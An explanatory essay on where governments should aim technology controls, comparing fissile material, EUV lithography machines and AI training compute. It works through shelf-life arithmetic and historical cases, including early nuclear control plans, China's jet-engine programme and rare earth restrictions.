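# Aiming technology controls at inputs whose costs do not fall

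## What a technology control is, and the three pairs compared

A technology control is a legal or practical restriction on who may obtain an item, material, machine or piece of knowledge. Governments use them to keep dangerous or strategically valuable technologies from spreading. Making a nuclear bomb, an advanced computer chip or a powerful AI model requires many inputs, and no government can watch them all. If a government could restrict only one, should it choose the one that stays expensive?

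Controls on inputs whose costs do not fall are attractive because cheap things spread widely, and a ban on them has to reach ever more people. It is harder to say whether an expensive input keeps anyone out, partly because "expensive" has more than one meaning.

### The vocabulary of controls

In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China. These machines print the finest patterns on computer chips. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) write in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that export controls have kept every EUV machine out of China since. An EUV machine is an *input*, something a producer needs to reach a capability. The *capability* is what the government wants to keep from spreading, here the ability to make the most advanced chips in volume.

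A *chokepoint* is an essential input that few suppliers sell and that has no good substitute. The EUV machine is one, since only the Dutch firm ASML makes it. Nuclear equipment fits the definition less well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries with common rules for nuclear trade.

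A *route* is one way of getting the capability, such as buying, smuggling, copying or using a different process. A ban on selling a country EUV machines, for example, does not stop it from smuggling in finished chips.

Controls can achieve *denial*, where the target never gets the capability, or only *delay*, where the target gets it later. For example, controls achieve denial if a state gives up its bomb programme because it can't get uranium, and delay if they make the state test its first bomb ten years late. For AI, Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may have more influence on when a capability becomes available, and to whom, than on whether it becomes available at all.

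The *shelf life* of a control is the time from its start until the target can get the capability anyway. If a chip ban began in 2020 and the target could make the chips despite the ban by 2035, its shelf life would be 15 years. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses a related term, "adaptation buffer", for the period when people know what an AI system can do but bad actors cannot yet get one. Toner wants governments to use that period to build defences.

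### Fissile material and the bomb design

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction: a neutron splits a heavy atom, which throws out more neutrons, which split more atoms. Very few materials can keep this going fast enough to explode. The two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and fissile material is the common name for both. (Physicists use the word a little differently. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) applies "fissile" to atoms that sustain a chain reaction with slowed-down neutrons, as in a power reactor, and has a separate term, "nuclear-explosive material", for what goes into a bomb.)

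*Enrichment* means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and 99.3 per cent uranium-238, a slightly heavier form, or isotope, of the same element. Power stations run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Frequently Asked Questions About Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*. For weapons, the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives a figure of at least 90 per cent. Lower grades of highly enriched uranium also work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, but the bomb then needs more uranium and is larger and heavier.

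An enrichment plant processes uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. In the most familiar design, the gas enters a centrifuge, a cylinder that spins at high speed, so that the heavier molecules move to the wall and the lighter ones collect near the centre. One pass changes the mixture only slightly, so plants connect the cylinders in long lines, as the NRC's *Gas centrifuge* describes. Each cylinder feeds its slightly enriched gas to the next and returns the depleted gas to the one before. Reactors make plutonium from uranium-238, and a chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel.

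A bomb needs little uranium or plutonium by weight, but producing it takes a lot of effort. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, assumes a bomb takes at least 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. At 90 per cent enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Even a plant that extracted all the uranium-235 from natural uranium would need more than three tonnes of it to get that much.

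A bomb design, by contrast, is information. It shows how to bring the material together quickly enough, and which explosives and firing circuits will do it. American college students have produced plausible designs from unclassified sources. The Carnegie Endowment judges that most states could design an early type of bomb, and that the major technical barrier is getting the fissile material. A technically advanced state could perhaps match the Nagasaki bomb with 5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a fifth of the IAEA's figure, so skill in design can replace some of the material, but not the last few kilograms.

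### Lithography machines and the chips they print

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and use lithography to print the pattern of each layer. ASML describes its lithography machines as projectors. Light passes through a mask, a blueprint four times larger than the pattern on the chip, and the optics shrink the image onto the light-sensitive wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, until copies cover the wafer. Chipmakers repeat this process 100 or more times to complete a chip.

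A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k₁ is a factor representing the rest of the printing process. The older machines, called immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), send light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that an aperture above 1 was impossible without the water, and that the best machines reach 1.35 with it. The standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but its light has a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. At equal k₁, feature size depends on wavelength divided by aperture, which is about 143 for the DUV machine (193 ÷ 1.35) and about 41 for the EUV machine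 (13.5 ÷ 0.33). The EUV machine would therefore print features about three and a half times smaller. In practice the gap is a little narrower, because chipmakers have driven k₁ lower on the older machines. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives a feature size of 38 nanometres for 193-nanometre light, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives 13 nanometres for the standard EUV machine.

The same short wavelength makes EUV machines very hard to build. Most materials absorb the light, so lenses are useless, and ASML had to develop mirrors that work in a vacuum and are smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. Low and colleagues count more than 100,000 components in each machine.

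DUV machines can print finer patterns than their optics alone would allow through *multipatterning*, in which a chipmaker prints one layer in several passes, each with its own mask. Low and colleagues put the limit of this technique at the 7 nm node, or generation of chipmaking. Each extra pass adds a step in the factory, and Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, give the removal of many such steps as one reason for moving to EUV. Factories with EUV machines still use DUV machines for all but the most intricate layers.

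Controlling the chips is very different from controlling the machines. ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Toner estimates that a single computing cluster used to train the strongest AI models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

### Training runs and model architectures

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes a large amount of text, images or other data, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the results. A *training run* is one such process from start to finish, and a *frontier training run* produces one of the strongest models of its time.

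*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, since revoked, required US companies to tell the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶, but ten thousand such chips running together continuously would take about four months.

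A *model architecture* is the plan of the network, including how many layers it has and how they connect. Like a bomb design, it is information. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and anyone may build on it. Better architectures and training methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability.

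Sastry and colleagues compare all this with uranium. In their analogy a chip is like a centrifuge and a data centre like an enrichment plant, and training and enrichment are both lengthy, costly and possible to monitor. They also point out that the analogy fails once a model is trained, because anyone who obtains a copy of its weights can run it with far less computing power than training required. A stolen bomb design gives its owner no comparable shortcut. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, accepting that enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck but denying that AI has an equivalent.

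Chips do not exactly fit the pattern of the other two fields. Bomb designs and AI architectures are knowledge that a producer combines with expensive material or computing. In chipmaking, the expensive machine produces the chips, which then supply the computing for training runs. A ban on EUV machines can therefore also slow AI development indirectly.

### Three meanings of cost

People who say that an input's cost does not fall may mean its market price. The price of EUV machines has risen. AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production* quotes ASML's chief executive as reporting sales of 26 machines for about €2.8 billion in 2019, or €108 million each. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives EUV system sales of €11.6 billion for 2025, or €242 million for each of the 48 machines. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives a lower range of €170 million to €200 million for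 an ordinary machine, still far above the 2019 average. Some of the increase pays for quality, since the newer models process more wafers.

A country under an export ban cannot buy an EUV machine at any price, so it faces a second cost, that of developing one from scratch. ASML invested more than €6 billion in EUV research and development over 17 years, about what 25 machines cost at the 2025 average price. A newcomer might spend less because it knows the method works, or much more because it lacks ASML's network of 5,100 suppliers.

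The third cost is that of getting the final capability by any route, and it can fall sharply while the market price of the input rises. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, then among the strongest language models, for about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy beat its average score on a set of 22 tests with a run that took three hours on eight chips and cost about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to Karpathy's note, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Frontier training runs, meanwhile, became more expensive, and by early 2024 they often cost tens of millions of dollars, as Sastry and colleagues report. A government that had restricted frontier runs in 2019 would have picked an input whose price kept rising for years, while the capability it was guarding became cheap to reproduce.

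Toner bases a policy distinction on this divergence. A "frontier target" is whatever the strongest systems can do at the time, and it stays expensive to reach. A "fixed-capability target" is one particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, and it gets cheaper every year once somebody has achieved it. Toner asks the reader to imagine that a small nuclear bomb needed less uranium and a lower level of enrichment each year, even if the price of a kilogram of uranium stayed the same. Inspectors could begin with the big enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

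Shelf life therefore depends on the third cost. The market price and the cost of making an input from nothing matter only while every affordable route requires that input.

There are three positions on what to restrict. The first is to control the input that stays expensive. Critics reply that expensive inputs also stop being barriers as targets learn to make them or work around them. Others would restrict the product even as it gets cheaper, with a limit that moves as the technology improves. The disagreement depends on four questions of fact: whether fissile material has remained the hard part of making a bomb, whether a country cut off from EUV machines can build its own, whether it can get advanced chips without those machines, and whether the cost of frontier training runs protects the resulting models.

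## The case for controlling the input that stays expensive

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee to study how governments could jointly control atomic energy. Its leaders, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, asked consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to draft a proposal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished that March, makes an unusually clear case for basing a control on something that technical progress will not change.

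### Uranium as an anchor

The consultants saw "firm anchor points" on which a control could rest, and the most important was the need for uranium. They believed this even though they expected a constant stream of discoveries and had little doubt that people would find cheaper and simpler ways to make fissile material. Their position differed from two common views. Many Americans had first assumed that the atomic bomb depended on a few simple secrets. Opinion then swung to the view that the field was changing too quickly to base a policy on, and one high official reportedly expected atomic energy from clay before long.

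Scientists knew of perhaps a dozen kinds of atom that could split, but uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed controlling it. Thorium, which is slightly more abundant, cannot do so alone, but a country with a fairly large amount of uranium could use it to turn thorium into bomb material. The report therefore proposed rules for thorium too, in case some uranium escaped control. Rich deposits of either element seemed to form only under special conditions, so inspectors could concentrate on areas with those conditions.

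None of this depends on the price of uranium, because a bomb-maker would still need the ore even if it became cheaper to mine and easier to process. The consultants wanted an arrangement that would hold for "the next decade or two", and they thought that adding another material later would be easier than setting up the first system. They also believed that nobody would be able to fuse light atoms on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States set off a fusion explosion within that time, in 1952. A hydrogen bomb still needs fissile material, though, because it uses a fission bomb to start the fusion.

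The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough good plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. Their list of dangerous activities was short:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium by any known method
- running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it
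- research and development in atomic explosives

An international agency would have a monopoly on all of these. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the chances of safety "hopeless" if nations carry on such work themselves. Nations and private firms could do the rest freely, including medical work with radioactive tracers and research with small reactors. They could also run power stations under light supervision, as long as the fuel was "denatured" with an additive that made it unsuitable for explosives. A country that seized the fuel from one such power station would need perhaps two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

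Secrecy could not have achieved the same result. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), scientists around the world knew by the start of the war that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. Ideas and techniques had also changed so much in one year that there was no fixed set of secrets to keep. The consultants even advised against shutting outside experts out of the dangerous work. They expected the boundary between dangerous and safe work to change, and thought an agency unable to redraw it would not deserve confidence.

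The plan never took effect. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the talks with the Soviet Union had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe think mistrust and conflicting interests would have defeated almost any scheme, so the failure is weak evidence against choosing uranium as the input to control.

Nearly eighty years later, Muth's *Open-Source Nukes* took the same reasoning much further, proposing to guard fissile material closely and publish tested designs for relatively low-yield fission bombs. Muth argues that knowledge spreads every year, while uranium becomes no more common and not much easier to enrich. Muth also argues that secrecy does harm by pushing states that want a bomb into hidden laboratories and underground tests, sometimes near populated areas. However, centrifuges cast doubt on the claim about enrichment. A good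 design also uses less material, so publishing anything better than a crude one would reduce the amount a thief or smuggler needs.

### Know-how and keystone equipment

In 1976 a US Defense Department panel seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that knowledge was the thing to control. The panel, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, studied exports of airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics to Communist countries. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually known as the Bucy report, puts design and manufacturing know-how first and treats everything else as secondary.

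The two reports are closer than they look, because the Bucy panel meant "the detail of how to do things", which a company's staff learn slowly by making the product, rather than scientific facts. The panel thought that such detail seldom leaks by accident, although a willing seller can teach it. It therefore ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, with those that involved the most teaching near the top. Turnkey factories, which the seller hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive training. Commercial brochures, trade exhibits and sales of products without technical manuals were at the bottom, and the panel wanted to free these from control. A buyer who took a product apart would rarely discover how the maker currently produced it.

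Some equipment also belonged near the top of the list. The panel called a machine "keystone" if it completes a production line and lets the owner use the line fully. Such a machine matters most when it is the only specialised item on the line. The EUV machine comes close to this, although a chip factory has other specialised tools.

A short control list also gives officials more time for the most serious cases, whatever the technology. The US export office received more than 200 licence applications a day, of which 20 to 25 were for Communist countries, and it seemed to give a routine sale as much attention as the transfer of a factory. The Defense Science Board panel proposed approving most product sales quickly so that officials would have time for the few transactions that could do serious damage. It accepted that some undesirable technology would get out as a result.

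The panel described a technological lead as "extremely perishable" because the leader has to find each improvement alone, while a follower also picks up whatever has become common knowledge. It found that export controls slow the spread of know-how best in fields that change rapidly, presumably because what leaks is soon out of date. This finding is in some tension with the rule of choosing an input that stays the same. Controls on uranium work because it is a permanent requirement, whereas controlling know-how preserves a lead only while the leader keeps improving.

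### How long a control lasts

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a stubborn cost is worth. Suppose that an item costs C today and the target can spend only B. The cost falls at a continuous yearly rate r, and the budget grows at a continuous yearly rate b. After t years the cost is C × e^(−rt) and the budget is B × e^(bt). The control runs out when the two are equal, so

shelf life = ln(C/B) ÷ (r + b)

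where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose an item costs $100 million and a target has $1 million to spend. The cost is 100 times the budget, and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61. If the budget grows by 10 per cent a year, its continuous growth rate, b, is 0.095. If the cost halves every two years, its continuous rate of decline, r, is 0.347. The control then lasts 4.61 ÷ (0.095 + 0.347), or about 10 years, by which time the item costs about $2.7 million and the target has that much. If the cost never falls, r is zero and the control lasts about 48 years.

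Shelf life in years, for an item that starts at 100 times the target's budget:

| Cost of the item | Budget stays flat | Budget grows 10% a year | Budget grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2 years | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Halves every 5 years | 33 | 20 | 14 |
| Never falls | no limit | 48 | 25 |

The target's budget growth hardly matters when the cost is falling quickly, but when the cost is steady, only budget growth can bring the item within reach, so the control amounts to denial only if the budget is flat as well. The starting price has a smaller effect than one might expect, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the price. With budgets growing at 10 per cent a year, making the item ten times as expensive at the start adds about 5 years if the cost halves every two years, and about 24 years if it never falls. A government that can choose between controlling a very expensive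 item and one whose cost is steady should usually control the one whose cost is steady.

In the formula, C has to be the cost of the cheapest route, which may bypass the controlled item. The formula also leaves out obstacles other than money. If a rich state's budget exceeds C from the first day, the formula gives a shelf life of zero, but the state may still need decades to succeed.

### Why some costs resist decline

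The strongest reason to control an input is that the technology physically can't work without it. Engineers can improve a mine or an enrichment plant, but they can't sustain a nuclear chain reaction in iron.

Minimum scale is another reason some inputs stay expensive. A bomb requires a minimum amount of fissile material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* used this fact to keep its controls narrow, exempting any stock or plant that was small compared with what a weapon requires. Factories have a similar threshold because much of the money is spent before the first unit is made. The United States stopped making the F-22 stealth fighter in 2011. Six years later, the Air Force commissioned a study of the cost of restarting production. The estimate was $10 billion, equal to a quarter of the cost of procuring the 194 additional aircraft that the study considered.

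Complexity is harder to pin down. Many products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and a typical fall is 20 per cent for each doubling of total production, but some improve much more slowly. An explanation comes from McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2011. In their model a product has many parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the cost of others that depend on it, so that every attempt at improvement affects d parts together. An inventor picks a part at random and draws new costs for all d of them. If the new total is lower, the inventor keeps the change, and otherwise discards it. After many attempts the cost follows a simple rule:

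cost is proportional to (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here γ is the difficulty of improving a single part. If γ = 1, then once costs have halved, a random change is half as likely to succeed as before when each part stands alone (d = 1), but only an eighth as likely when three parts have to change together (d = 3). To halve the cost again, the total number of attempts has to grow eightfold with three linked parts and about a thousandfold with ten.

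If the total number of attempts doubles every two years, the cost halves every two years when d is 1, every six years when d is 3 and every twenty years when d is 10. For the $100 million item and a budget growing at 10 per cent a year, the shelf-life formula gives a control that lasts about 10, 22 and 35 years in these three cases.

Two of the model's results make it harder for governments to predict which inputs will stay expensive. First, the long-run rate at which costs fall depends on the links between parts, not on the number of parts, so the 100,000 components in an EUV machine do not prove that it will stay expensive. Second, when one part has many more links than the others, it comes to dominate the cost, which then stays level for long periods and drops suddenly. Ten years of flat prices are therefore poor evidence that the price will stay flat.

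McNerney and colleagues had not tested the model against real designs, partly because γ is difficult to measure. They also point out that engineers do not search at random and often rearrange a design, which could reduce its links. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that this family of models leaves out the exchange between science and technology. The model gives good reason to expect tightly linked designs to improve slowly, but it is not a sound basis for deciding how long a control should last.

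Skill that nobody has written down can also stay expensive. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes how the United States tried to remake a material for refurbishing its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s. Few records survived and almost all the experts had retired or left, so the effort took ten years and more than $90 million. The Soviet Union had the reverse problem with quiet submarine propellers. It had what the Bucy panel called know-how, because a spy ring supplied information on how the Americans made them, but it lacked the keystone equipment, which was computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets could build.

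### China's long effort on jet engines

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying advanced weapons has become much harder over the past century. Their first case is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made every earlier one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Germany still caught up within three to five years because it could adapt skills from its steel and chemical industries.

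Their second case is China's attempt to match the F-22. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. China had far more help than Germany. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of US stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began, and was still inferior to the F-22. Copying had not saved much money either. One estimate put a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22.

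The engine was the worst problem. Modern fighters and airliners use turbofans, in which tiny errors in casting a blade or drilling a cooling hole can destroy the engine. The Bucy panel had found US jet-engine makers unusually unwilling to share what they knew, because there were few of them and each new engine took years and a great deal of capital. But in 1976, the year of the panel's report, Britain's Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey turbofan. This was one of the most effective transfer methods on the panel's list, and Rolls-Royce cooperated fully. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, reports that people expected Chinese production to start in about ten years, but homegrown engines did not come off the line until 2013, 37 years after the sale.

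China had the money to develop jet engines but lacked the experience, which it had to build up through failed tests. It spent some $22 billion on a combat engine between 2010 and 2015, and the shelf-life formula would have predicted quick success for a buyer with that budget. Yet in 2015 its most advanced design exploded in a ground test. One earlier Chinese engine reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, while the Russian fighter it was meant to match could go 400. The blogger aakash, in *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"*, lists other features of the industry that make China's usual strengths less useful, including low margins, slow iteration and strict certification. Slow iteration matters a great deal in McNerney's model, where costs fall only as attempts accumulate.

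By December 2026 the gap had narrowed. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the J-20A, an upgraded version associated with the new WS-15 engine, flew in rehearsals for the Zhuhai airshow on 4 December. China began work on the WS-15 in the late 1990s. *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026) reports that China will also show a carrier fighter, the J-15T, with new Chinese engines in place of Russian ones.

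China's airliner engines are further behind. The C919 still flies with engines from CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. Yu (2026) writes in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* that the Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, has completed most of its certification tests and should win approval in 2027 or 2028. China must then test the engine on the C919 and certify the aircraft again, because a new engine counts as a major design change.

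Controls probably caused less of this delay than its length suggests. China had a British licence, Russian engines and Russian advisers. Holderness and colleagues also found that Chinese firms still relied on Germany, Japan and Italy for the most complex machine tools. These tools are keystone equipment, and those countries kept selling them. The case is strong evidence that some capabilities take decades to copy even with help, but it can't show how many years a strict embargo would have added.

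The main objection to Gilli and Gilli is that a determined state will eventually succeed. In Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli said that political scientists often told them that where there is a will, there is a way. The answer was that will does not shorten the process, because some skills come only with long practice. But the two researchers explicitly deny that China is destined to fail. The engines of 2026 support both points. In 2019 Andrea Gilli also doubted that 3D printing would help with the most difficult components. Yu cites an industry writer who saw some complex parts of the new Chinese engines made that way, although these may not be the hardest ones.

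Outside forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The planners of the Spey deal were far too optimistic. In 2011, INSS's *Buy, Build, or Steal* forecast that technical problems would delay the J-20 until about 2020, but it entered service in 2017 with stopgap engines. China got a usable fighter by accepting a worse engine, and a control aimed at the best engines would not have prevented that.

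Whether such a delay is enough depends on what the government fears. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) argues that second place can be worth little in a contest between stealth aircraft and radar, where a few loose fasteners can expose a fighter to detection. In that contest, a leader who keeps improving can stay safe with a control that only slows the follower. China's being second is much less reassuring to a neighbour with no stealth fighters.

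A control can also make the target country more determined to build the technology itself. During the 2025 trade dispute, the Trump administration suspended exports of jet engines to China, including those for the C919, and later restored the licences. Yu writes that the episode made the case for a Chinese engine more pressing. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, told the *South China Morning Post* that China must have one, for reasons well beyond commerce.

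## The case that costly inputs stop being a barrier too

China put a weaker engine in its J-20 stealth fighter when its best one was not ready. Critics of controls on costly inputs think this is typical, because the target of a control needs the capability rather than any particular input and will take whichever route it can afford first. A government that studies only the input it controls will therefore tend to overestimate how long the control will remain effective.

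### The cheapest route sets the date

The shelf-life formula covers one route at a time. When several routes exist, the control ends as soon as the target can afford any of them, so its shelf life is the shortest one:

shelf life = smallest value of ln(Cᵢ/B) ÷ (rᵢ + b) across all routes

Here Cᵢ is today's cost of a route and rᵢ is the continuous yearly rate at which that cost falls. As before, B is the target's budget and b is the budget's growth rate.

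The same target as before has $1 million to spend, and its budget grows by 10 per cent a year, a continuous rate of 0.095. The direct route costs a steady $100 million, so the target can afford it after 48 years. A substitute process costs $1 billion today, but its cost halves every three years, a continuous rate of 0.231. It now costs 1,000 times the budget, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so the target can afford it after 6.91 ÷ (0.231 + 0.095), or about 21 years, when the cost and the budget are both about $7.5 million.

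Officials could easily overlook the substitute because it costs more than the direct route for the first ten years. They might also misdirect their effort. Making the controlled input ten times as expensive would delay the direct route by another 24 years, but the substitute would still make the control ineffective after 21 years.

Smuggling may be quicker than either. If a smuggler can supply what the target needs for a steady $5 million, that route opens after 17 years. Better policing could raise the smuggler's price by 5 per cent a year, in which case the route would open after 35 years and the substitute process would open first.

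| Route | Cost today | Change in cost | Opens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $100 million | none | 48 years |
| Substitute process | $1 billion | halves every 3 years | 21 years |
| Smuggling | $5 million | none | 17 years |
| Smuggling, with better policing | $5 million | rises 5% a year | 35 years |

Nobody can list routes that have not been invented yet, so a critic can always suppose that one will turn up. That supposition would count equally against every control. The argument is strongest against controls on inputs that are merely expensive. It is weaker against controls on uranium, because every known route to a fission bomb starts with uranium.

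### How barriers disappear

A costly input can stop being a barrier when someone invents a cheaper process, another input takes its place, the target learns to make it, or it leaks from someone who already has it.

Uranium enrichment is one process that has become cheaper. The plant the United States built at Oak Ridge during the Second World War covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimates that by 2014 a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million and would have fitted in a school cafeteria (quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025).

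Bomb-makers can also substitute one input for another. Plutonium can replace highly enriched uranium, so a government that guarded only enrichment plants would not stop them from making plutonium in reactors. Learning to use less of an input also weakens controls on it.

Home production, which China is attempting with lithography machines, tends to be slow to establish but permanent. Once a country has paid for the research and trained the staff, each further machine costs much less than the first, and a new embargo does little harm.

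Leaks often remove a barrier faster than falling costs do. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how centrifuge technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Knowledge can spread this way because each recipient can pass it on and still keep it, whereas smuggled material runs out, so a smuggler has to succeed repeatedly.

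### Kemp's argument about growing abilities

Domestic production can get easier even if nobody improves the technology. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this has happened with nuclear weapons. As quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp writes that the technology they require has stood still while the abilities of states have grown steadily for half a century. Engineering tools that were state of the art in the 1950s are now ordinary. Kemp concludes, partly from the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes, that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. In MIT News' interview *3 Questions*, Kemp accepts that technology was once a real barrier but says that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

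This challenge to the rule is serious because it applies even to an input whose cost never falls. In the shelf-life formula, it concerns b, the growth of the target's budget, if that budget includes skills and tools as well as money. When the cost is steady, the date depends heavily on b.

Gilli and Gilli found the opposite trend in combat aircraft, which became harder to copy as each generation grew more complex. Both findings can be true because a basic bomb is what Toner calls a fixed-capability target, while matching the best American fighter is a frontier target. Kemp's argument therefore applies well to old technologies that remain dangerous, but poorly to competition over the most advanced ones.

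Kemp concludes that policy must turn to states' motives. Governments should reduce the threats that make states want nuclear weapons and strengthen the norms against these weapons, so that people condemn leaders who seek a bomb instead of admiring them. Most states that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, and Kemp thinks this is because they value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, above all the United States. The difficult cases are isolated states, such as North Korea, and states that fear for their existence.

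Kemp points to chemical and biological weapons as a precedent for strong norms. The comparison is not very reassuring, since a frightened government has much more to gain from a nuclear deterrent than from nerve gas. A state's motives can also change faster than its industrial capacity. A state that feels secure today may face a new enemy in five years, and by then it may already have centrifuges.

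Kemp does not want to abolish controls. They still make high-performance centrifuges and other ways of producing bomb material harder to get, according to Nextgov, and they make things harder for states that run research programmes badly, such as Libya. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that controls force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time fixing faults. Jenkins sees Kemp as an heir to Niels Bohr and Oppenheimer, who thought controls could be only a temporary hurdle and lasting protection had to come from politics.

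### The incentive to escape

In the worked example, the cost of the substitute process falls at a fixed rate. In practice, a control may speed up the fall by giving people a reason to work on the substitute. If its cost halved every two years instead of every three, the control would last about 16 years instead of 21.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* why the incentive to innovate can be strongest for the inputs that are hardest to replace. Suppose the price of an ingredient rises tenfold. A manufacturer with an easy alternative switches to it and has little reason to innovate, but one without an alternative keeps buying nearly as much. Its bill rises almost tenfold, and so does the saving from any invention that halves the amount it needs. The lack of a good substitute, which makes a chokepoint powerful, therefore also increases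 the reward for inventing one.

A country that holds a chokepoint might keep it by using it only briefly. *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025), by the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), models export restrictions as a game between China and its customers. If China restricts exports for several years, prices stay high and the customers build their own capacity. If it lifts the restrictions after a short time, prices fall before the new plants are finished, investors lose interest and China keeps its position. Customers who expect further restrictions may invest anyway, even at a loss.

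### Rare earths after 2010

The rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, catalysts, lamps and heat-resistant coatings. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, describes them as fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine profitably. They are also hard to separate because they are chemically so similar. A magnet maker therefore needs a mine, a refinery that separates the elements, and a plant that turns the resulting oxides into metal.

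China restricts rare earth exports mainly to gain leverage over its customers, and it still sells to many of the countries it pressures. Its restrictions are therefore an imperfect test of controls meant to stop a capability from spreading. They are still a good test of whether buyers can get around a chokepoint, and buyers have had an unusually long time to try, more than fifteen years.

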